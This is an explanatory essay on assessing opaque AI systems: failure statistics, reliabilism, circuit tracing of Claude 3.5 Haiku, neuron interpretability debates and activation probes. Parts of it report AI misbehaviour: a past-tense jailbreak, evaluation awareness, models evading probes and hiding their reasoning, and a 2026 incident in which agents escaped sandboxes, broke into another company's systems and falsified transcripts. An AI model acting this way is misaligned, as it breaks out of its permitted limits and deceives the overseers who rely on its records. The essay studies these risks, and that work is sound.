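# Knowing what an AI system can do and how it fails without fully understanding its internals

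## What can be known about a system whose workings cannot be read

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers can look up every number in a large network, but nobody can yet explain step by step why a particular input led to a particular output. People use these systems anyway, to read medical scans, drive cars and write software, so they need some other basis for deciding when to rely on them. Part of that basis comes from research into what happens inside the network, but most of it comes from watching the network's behaviour, counting the errors and finding where they cluster.

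### Why a trained network is opaque

Programmers write ordinary software line by line. If a program stops an account from going below zero, a programmer wrote a line that does this, and another programmer can find and read it. A neural network has no such lines. It consists of layers of units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how training works. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After enough examples, the network can translate a sentence or recognise a face. That ability exists only as the final values of the weights, and a general-purpose model has billions or trillions of them.

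Developers design an AI system's training process rather than the abilities it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do.

The components that engineers build into a neural network do not correspond to the parts of its computation. While the network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, the layer's *activation*, with one number per neuron. Researchers found that a single neuron tends to respond to several kinds of thing. If each neuron responded to only one, such as dogs or the past tense, reading the network neuron by neuron would be tedious but possible. Larger components turned out to be no easier to read, and some of what a language model represents may stretch across several layers.

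A network can also learn a method quite unlike a person's. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers worked out only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, a technique that breaks a signal into waves. They also cite image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The second case is more worrying in practice because such a model does well on anglers' photographs, and those results don't reveal that it might do worse on a fish in the sea.

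Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. *Grounds for trust* (2019), by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, reworks this in terms of access, so that a process is opaque when the person cannot reach and survey all the steps of the justification. Under either definition, a network whose weights anyone can download is still opaque, since no one can survey a trillion numbers and see why they yield a particular answer. Both definitions also make opacity relative to a person and a time, so research may be able to reduce it.

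### How it works, what it does, when it fails

Knowing how a network works would mean having a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of the internal steps that turn an input into an output, precise enough for researchers to test by changing those steps. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such explanations. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. Anyone who could predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs would also have the other two kinds of knowledge.

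A system whose workings cannot be read can still be studied with *behavioural tests*, which look only at inputs and outputs. These tests are good at showing what a system does. Knowing when it fails is harder, because a score of 95% does not show what the other 5% of cases have in common, if anything. Access to the inner workings would not by itself solve this, since programmers can read every line of conventional software and are still surprised by its bugs.

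In medicine, regulators have long been able to approve a drug because it worked in trials, before anyone knew its mechanism. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a more extreme case, a recent thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. Would people take a cancer treatment that an AI had produced if it had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understood how the AI had found it? Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer obviously would.

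They are probably right about the patient. But trials are a better guide to how a drug will behave than tests are to how an AI system will. Pharmacies sell the same compound that was used in the trial, whereas developers revise their models all the time. A drug is also meant for a named condition at a set dose, while people use a general-purpose model for whatever they think of.

### The basic terms

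*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses KIARA, a research project that equips remote-controlled rescue robots to explore dangerous sites, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The example here uses one of these robots, which recognises objects, helps its operator open doors and draws a map of radiation levels. The ship, the storeroom and the figures in the table are invented, but the limits of the radiation map are real.

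| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A kind of task the system can complete under stated conditions | The robot can open an unlocked door while an officer steers it from outside. |
| Failure mode | A recurring way of going wrong, with the conditions that bring it about | The map misleads when the radiation comes from something that is not solid, as in a contaminated laboratory. |
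| Reliability | The rate of correct performance under stated conditions | In lit corridors the robot labels 98 doors in 100 correctly. |
| Operating conditions | The range of inputs and settings for which the system has passed testing and approval | The map's approval covers rooms in which every source is a solid object. |
| Distribution shift | A difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in use | A robot that learned doors from office buildings goes aboard a ship. |
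| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right | Of the objects labelled "door, 70%", seven in ten are doors. |
| Calibrated trust | Reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand | The officer follows the map in a storeroom and takes out a hand-held meter in the laboratory. |

Much confusion about AI comes from treating capability and reliability as the same thing. By 2025 leading models could pass medical examinations, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

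The last two rows also differ, because calibration is a property of the system and trust is an attitude of the person reading the screen. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a display reading "door, 100%". A novice may well conclude too hastily that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful and form a sound belief from the same output.

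### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails on each trial with some fixed probability p, which nobody knows. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now testers run n trials and see no failures. A high failure rate would make that result a fluke, so they can rule out high values of p. By convention they draw the line where a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

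(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Hence

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1% (0.994% by exact calculation). After 30,000 such trials, the limit is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The 95% means that testers who always set the limit this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty.

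Whether a 1% limit is acceptable depends on how often people use the system. For a service that handles a million requests a day, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with as many as 10,000 failures a day, and 30,000 such trials with as many as 100. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot rule out the higher one. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers need three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials.

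Even a correct limit applies only to the average failure rate. A 1% rate could mean that a system has a small risk of failing on every input, or that it always fails on one input in a hundred. The second kind of system is far easier to use safely if someone has found out which inputs cause the failures, but the formula cannot identify them.

The derivation also rests on assumptions that tests of AI systems often violate, such as the assumption that trials are independent. If testers write 30 questions and reword each one ten times, they may count 300 trials. But if all the rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the limit is nearly 10%.

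The trials must also resemble the system's actual use, ideally as a random sample of it. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results in testing and behaviour in the world. In one of their examples, researchers got past the safety training of language models by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. In another, models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

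The system also has to stay the same from one trial to the next and between testing and use. After an update, a clean test record describes a model that is no longer running. The system must also not behave differently because it is being tested. A drug cannot detect that it is in a trial, but some language models can sometimes recognise a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

Counting failures also assumes that someone can recognise them. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI of its own workshop, lists among inadequate instruments benchmarks on which models had already overtaken the expert graders. If graders can no longer tell a subtle error from a correct answer, zero recorded failures may be very weak evidence that the system made none.

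### Whether a track record can justify reliance

When a system has been tested as well as anyone could ask, its good record may be a reason to believe its next output, even if nobody can say how the system arrived at it. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, October 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with an apparent example. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has made predictions for more than 200 million of them, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Given that record, Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

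The theory behind this intuition is *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works, and people were right to trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies the same standard to beliefs that result from computational processes. To show that a process is reliable, they look to verification and validation, robustness checks, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. Nearly all of this evidence lies outside the system's inner workings, so Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls the view an externalist epistemology of algorithms.

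The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reviews well-known problems with reliabilism, several of which apply almost directly to AI. In Laurence BonJour's example, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think so. Through this power, Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and a reliable process produced it, yet most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it. People who use an AI system that happens to be reliable, but that nobody has checked, are in the same position. Computational reliabilism addresses this problem by also requiring people to give reasons for thinking the process is reliable. Philosophers working on the general theory have been moving in the same direction, and *Reliabilism and Its Rivals* (2026) pays particular attention to hybrid theories that combine reliability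 with the believer's evidence.

Those reasons must come from an independent source, however. Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though her check could never have shown it to be wrong. Developers who grade a model's answers with another copy of the same model risk making a similar mistake.

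The *generality problem* is probably the most serious in practice. Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes it is a maple. The belief came from vision, but also from vision in good light and from vision of maple trees in good light. Each description has its own success rate, and it is not obvious which one counts. Similarly, AlphaFold 2's next prediction is one of 200 million, but it may also concern a protein from an unusual family on which the network does badly. Goldman replies that people often judge processes reliable without being able to specify them. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and rightly concludes that she has a reliable technique, whatever it is. Goldman's reply seems right as long as Geraldine keeps shooting from roughly the same places, but Henry has learned little about her shots from the halfway line.

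Weather forecasts are better now than they were twenty years ago, so it is also unclear which years should count towards their reliability today. The philosophers' worries look a lot like the statistician's assumptions. A track record supports relying on a system in cases like those the record covers, if the version in use is the one that was tested and the test was one it could have failed.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that the process to assess includes the person who reads the output and forms a belief from it, and that the required success rate rises with the stakes. A radiation map, for example, needs a lower error rate than a film recommendation. Most users cannot make this assessment themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Certifiers need a description of the system's main parts, its design choices and the problems its developers foresee, which requires some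 transparency, though far less than a full explanation.

Not everyone accepts that a test record is enough. Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can answer for their work. On this view, an AI system cannot answer for anything, so scientists can only rely on it, and they do so blindly because it is opaque. Peters (2024) disputes this in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*. Certification partly answers the objection, since a certifier can answer for the test record even if nobody can answer for the system's internal steps.

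Reliabilism helps less when a competent person and the system disagree, a problem at the centre of the dispute over opaque medical systems. A reliabilist would advise deferring to whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that computational reliabilism is, for now, insufficient to settle such conflicts. One reason for doubt is that a system that is right more often than doctors overall may still be wrong about a particular patient, and the doctor may have noticed why.

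### The state of explanation and assurance in 2026

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that neither explanation nor assurance was yet dependable for general-purpose AI. They found that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that the techniques for doing so need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. They also noted that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour or consistently give correct answers.

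Their evidence stops at December 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. But *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a July workshop that brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations, is not much more encouraging. Besides the overtaken graders, it lists tests that ran on a fraction of the computing power models get in real use, and interpretations that assumed the wrong structure inside the network. It also notes that a model can learn to evade *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train to detect some property from a network's activations.

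## Tracing the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and whether full explanation can scale

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of the most detailed explanations anyone had given of individual outputs from a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The work is a fair test of how far explanation can go, because the researchers had full access to the model and reported how often the method failed.

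### Rewriting the model in readable units

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and produces one new token at a time. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another. Between them, layers called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position. The MLPs contain the neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

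Researchers who accept this explanation look for better units than neurons. One tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train to rebuild a model's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which can be active at once. They call these units *features*, and many match something a person can name, such as Texas or the word "digital".

A sparse autoencoder shows what is present at one layer, but not how the model got from one layer to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to imitate the MLPs themselves. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If x(k) is the model's state at layer k, then the feature activations a(k) and the imitation ŷ(k) of the MLP's output are

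a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) a(1) + D(2→k) a(2) + … + D(k→k) a(k)

Here E and D are tables of weights that the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ(k) and the MLP's true output, and it also penalises the transcoder for having many active features. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features for people to read, but it makes the transcoder's output match the MLP's less closely.

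The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. To test how closely a transcoder can imitate a model, Ameisen and colleagues used one to replace all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but without high confidence, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

A substitute that is wrong half the time explains little, so the researchers repair it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record every difference between its activations and the transcoder's, and add these differences to the substitute as *error nodes*. They also fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. The repaired substitute gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the repairs guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two reach the output in the same way. Ameisen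 and colleagues compare the repaired substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

The researchers draw an *attribution graph* from the repaired substitute. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An edge from one feature to another has strength a × w, where a is the first feature's activation on this prompt and w is the weight connecting the two. If a Texas feature had activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. A feature's incoming edges add up to exactly the input it receives. The researchers froze the attention patterns because the sum would not be this simple if they could vary.

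About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. At its standard setting, it removes about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. Researchers then group related features by hand, because none of the automatic methods Ameisen and colleagues tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

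### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might have been trained on so many similar sentences that it goes straight from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph, with the shortcut operating alongside the longer one. On the longer route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model towards naming a capital. Those features and the Texas features together activate features for saying "Austin".

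A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the results. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the features for naming a capital hardly changed, as the graph predicted. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

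In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that stood for California. When they activated those features on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. In some other swaps, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly to change the output. The new features in those swaps stood for a place that is not a US state.

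So the researchers have a mechanistic explanation for this one completion. The method can also reveal things that a behavioural test would miss. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, and suppressing them there changed how that line ended.

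### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. They write that even in those cases, their findings cover a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A reader who took the Dallas and rhyming couplet examples as typical would badly overestimate how much of Claude 3.5 Haiku anyone understood.

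One large gap is attention. The researchers copy the attention patterns from the original run, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another, but not why. Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they gave the 18-layer model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by the first letter of its abbreviation. The model correctly added "DAG". The graph traced each of these letters back to its word, but "National" had almost no influence in it. The researchers suspect that this word mattered mainly by changing where the model attended, which their method does not explain. Their interventions also hold the attention patterns fixed, so these checks miss such effects too.

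Another gap is error nodes, which measure how much of the computation the transcoder failed to reproduce. No one can interpret them, so a path that begins at an error node has no known origin. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues apply each intervention over a range of layers, and the method guarantees that direct effects within that range agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

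The work is also slow. When Anthropic announced the research, it said that prompts of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Each graph applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts, but found that many of the strongest ones linked features that are never active together, so those connections have no effect. They could partly filter these out by counting how often features occur together, but the filter introduced its own distortions.

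### What explanation in real time would take

An attribution graph explains, after the fact, why a model chose one token. To follow a model as it works, someone would need to understand a graph for each important token before the output took effect. If a graph took two hours to read, explaining every token in a 500-token reply, which the model writes in seconds, would take 1,000 hours. Most tokens probably don't need investigating, but even if only one in a hundred did, the explanation would take ten hours.

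Besides faster reading, full explanation would require a method that succeeds on nearly every prompt instead of a quarter of them, includes attention, and leaves errors too small to contain anything important. Developers would also have to train a new transcoder whenever they updated the model. The tasks have become more complex too. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques struggle with "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*), none of which the Dallas example involves.

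AI agents could do much of the labour. An agent can label features, propose groupings, run interventions and start again when a prediction fails, and thousands of agents can work at once. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce plans to go further by training a model to answer plain-language questions about another model. It would train first on a large and varied collection of experiments on the other model, then on oversight tasks with answers that a computer can verify. An overseer could ask it whether the other model is really trying to solve the task at hand, or whether that model's written reasoning affected its answer or it had already chosen the answer beforehand.

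Such an assistant might well answer in seconds. It would also be a large neural network that nobody can interpret, so the overseer would have to rely on its track record, as people do with any opaque system. Using one opaque model to explain another is only partly circular, because many claims about a model's internals are easy to check. If the assistant predicts that replacing one group of features will change "Austin" to "Sacramento", a program can make the replacement and compare the output with the prediction. A claim that nothing else in the model matters is much harder to check, since no single experiment tests it.

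### Two arguments against relying on full explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that the difficulty is more fundamental than the labour required. An explanation that a person can grasp has to be tiny compared with a large model, so producing one means compressing the model drastically, which discards rare cases. Those cases are often the ones that matter for safety. An explanation that is right about 99.9% of a model's behaviour may omit the circumstances in which the model does something catastrophic.

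This argument is strong against a general summary of a model, but weaker against an explanation of a single output. The pruning algorithm keeps whatever most influenced that output, so if an unusual mechanism produced it, that mechanism should dominate the graph, provided the transcoder captured it. But researchers have to choose which prompts to examine, and if they don't know what triggers a rare failure, they can explain a thousand ordinary outputs perfectly and never find it.

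Another possible reply is that an explanation need not be short enough for a person to understand. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is trying to build programs that estimate a model's behaviour from its structure. No human would read the explanation, so it would not need to be compressed. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the hope of watching training add structure to the model, using that structure to improve the estimate, and then calculating something like the probability of catastrophic failure. Testers who count failures need millions of clean trials to rule out a very rare one, whereas Winer's estimator would ideally give a figure even if no one had ever seen the model fail. For now this is a research programme, and Winer calls the whole sequence "hoped-for".

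Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in the same month as Hendrycks and Hiscott. Nanda thinks interpretability can find evidence of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, but doubts that it can show a model is free of misalignment. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment", though "failure to do so tells us little".

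For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the rhyming couplets they examined. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word the model planned, and they could not tell which. If they had been looking for deception, they could not have interpreted about half their results.

Some invented numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose that 10% of models like this one are deceptive, and that an audit of the internals flags 60% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. When the audit flags a model, the probability that it is deceptive rises from 10% to 87%:

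0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.87

When the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model is deceptive falls to about 4%, which would be useful to know. But if the audit catches only 10% of deceptive models, a clean result lowers the probability only from 10% to 9%, while a flag still raises it to 53%. To tell which of these audits they have, researchers would need many advanced models already known to be deceptive, ideally ones that nobody deliberately made deceptive, and no one has such a collection.

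Nanda does not consider behavioural methods highly reliable either, and did not conclude that developers should go back to them. A later incident supports this view. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry recounts that investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Even so, the investigators depended on a record that the agents had tampered with, and as far as the published reports show, no one examined the model's internals.

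According to Henry, Nanda does not expect any current line of research to yield highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. On that view, imperfect methods have to back one another up. Nanda also thinks that interpretability's help with systems that precede superintelligence "would be enough to justify investment" in it.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are the right units for explaining it. Cammarata had helped to establish the opposite view, that networks are so tangled that researchers must train a second network to get something they can interpret. Much of the pessimism about explanation rests on that view.

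The essay begins by re-examining the evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Another much-cited example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there to read back later. Cammarata now finds that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no second published circuit with the same form.

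Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the design of deep networks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. In the improved version, which has the same size and training data, Cammarata rates 99% to 100% of them easily interpretable. This is the strongest part of the case because it offers a cause that others can test, which is that a poor design made the original neurons messy. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than the odder mixtures that superposition would predict.

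The essay's headline figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these directions, or *poles*, separately. About 90% of poles have one main function, around 7% have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. By contrast, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure.

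The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on several choices, including how weak an activation must be for the auditors to ignore it and what they count as a single job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditors' tool marked some of that neuron's activity as unrelated to its main job, but a closer look showed that the neuron was often anticipating the word "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. Cammarata reports that a closer look nearly always finds a connection like this, and that in small samples, counting only strong activations, the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%.

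That may be right, but an investigator who keeps looking for a link between two uses of a neuron will often find one, whether or not the link plays any role in the network. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough guide, included because early readers of the essay wanted a number.

A better safeguard against wishful labelling is to test whether a label predicts when a neuron is active. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports such a test on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of what each one does. A second model then used only the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That is a fairly easy test, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado"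 can be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron also responds to mentions of Utah.

In more demanding tests, they switched neurons off, which damaged the model's performance, and then put back activity simulated from the descriptions alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. They also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions contain information about the neurons. Tigges and colleagues also found that they could remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run and raise the model's average prediction error, its *loss*, by just 2.9%. Anyone reading the model could apparently ignore most of what its neurons do at a given moment. But Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect an average over ordinary text to hide rare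 and dangerous cases.

### From legible neurons to an explanation of behaviour

Other researchers had objected to Cammarata's essay before the companion paper came out. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. *Media Monitor* also reported that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and that he objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the larger picture. The companion paper partly addresses Potts's objection that the essay was a hunch, because it reports experiments that could have failed, but it does not address Hilton's objections.

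Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's of less than 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of a model's neurons for which someone can say what activates them. Hilton's is how much of the model's working anyone can explain, which also requires knowing what the neurons do together. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of them, not counting larger groups. Most pairs surely don't matter on any given input, but finding out which ones do is the larger part of the work. Labeling every neuron would still not explain why attention moves information from one token to another, because the neurons are all in the MLPs.

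In the Dallas example, a neuron or feature for Texas shows that the model represents Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had to trace the connections and swap Texas for California before they could conclude that the model used Texas to reach the answer "Austin".

Researchers can mispredict a model's behavior even when they know what its features represent and how they connect. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and they could name every part of the mechanism. One set of features works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and together these give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This seemed to confirm their account, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit matched that of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give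 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. If researchers can be surprised by a mechanism for adding two small numbers that they have just mapped, they will not be able to predict from a list of readable neurons when a model is going to deceive a user.

Cammarata accepts part of this. *Media Monitor* reports that the essay's claims have spread further than its author intended, and Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues have begun to study these combinations by tracing which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output. If neurons turn out to be good units of analysis, researchers could skip the transcoder and avoid its reconstruction errors. That would remove one obstacle to explaining behaviour, but the others would remain.

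### How two laboratories changed course

The research teams that had invested most heavily in full explanation have turned to more immediate goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to what the team calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now starts from problems that must be solved for advanced AI to go well, chooses those where its skills give it an advantage, and judges progress by experimental results. A method that helps with such a problem is worth having even if it leaves most of the network unexplained.

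Anthropic's team followed a similar path. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. That programme produced the attribution graphs. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

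Lindsey's reasons have more to do with how models behave than with disappointment in the graphs. As models improve, more of their thinking doesn't appear in their written reasoning, so people who monitor a model by reading what it writes may catch less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions ruled out. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was computing when it acted and which part of the situation prompted the action.

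They can often make progress on such a question without fully explaining the network. They use probes, and natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into text, to look for particular information without analysing the rest of the computation. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

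## Reading a model's internal states during an audit or in use

Researchers can use a model's activations to investigate quite narrow questions, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack or why the model replied in Russian to a message in English. How far they can trust the answers depends mostly on whether they can check them another way, which they often can't do for questions about a model's hidden aims or suspicions.

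### Probes that run on every request

To build a probe, researchers start with examples that people have labelled, such as prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack and prompts that don't. They run each prompt through the language model and save the activations from one layer near the middle. Then, without changing the language model, they train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict which group a prompt belongs to using only its activations.

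The simplest probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and averages these sums over the whole prompt. If x(j) is the activation at token j, w is the list of weights and n is the number of tokens, then

score = (w·x(1) + w·x(2) + … + w·x(n)) / n

Training adjusts w until attacks tend to score high and harmless prompts low. In use, the developer sets a threshold, and the system can block any prompt that scores above it.

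Probes need little extra computation because the language model already computes the activations when it processes the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a language model that reads and judges each prompt, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

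The first probes the researchers tried worked poorly on long prompts. The researchers trained them on short prompts, then tested them on attacks buried in whole code repositories, which made some prompts nearly a million tokens long. The simple averaging probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones, because averaging over more tokens dilutes the attack's signal. If 50 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contain the attack, they make up about 0.006% of the average.

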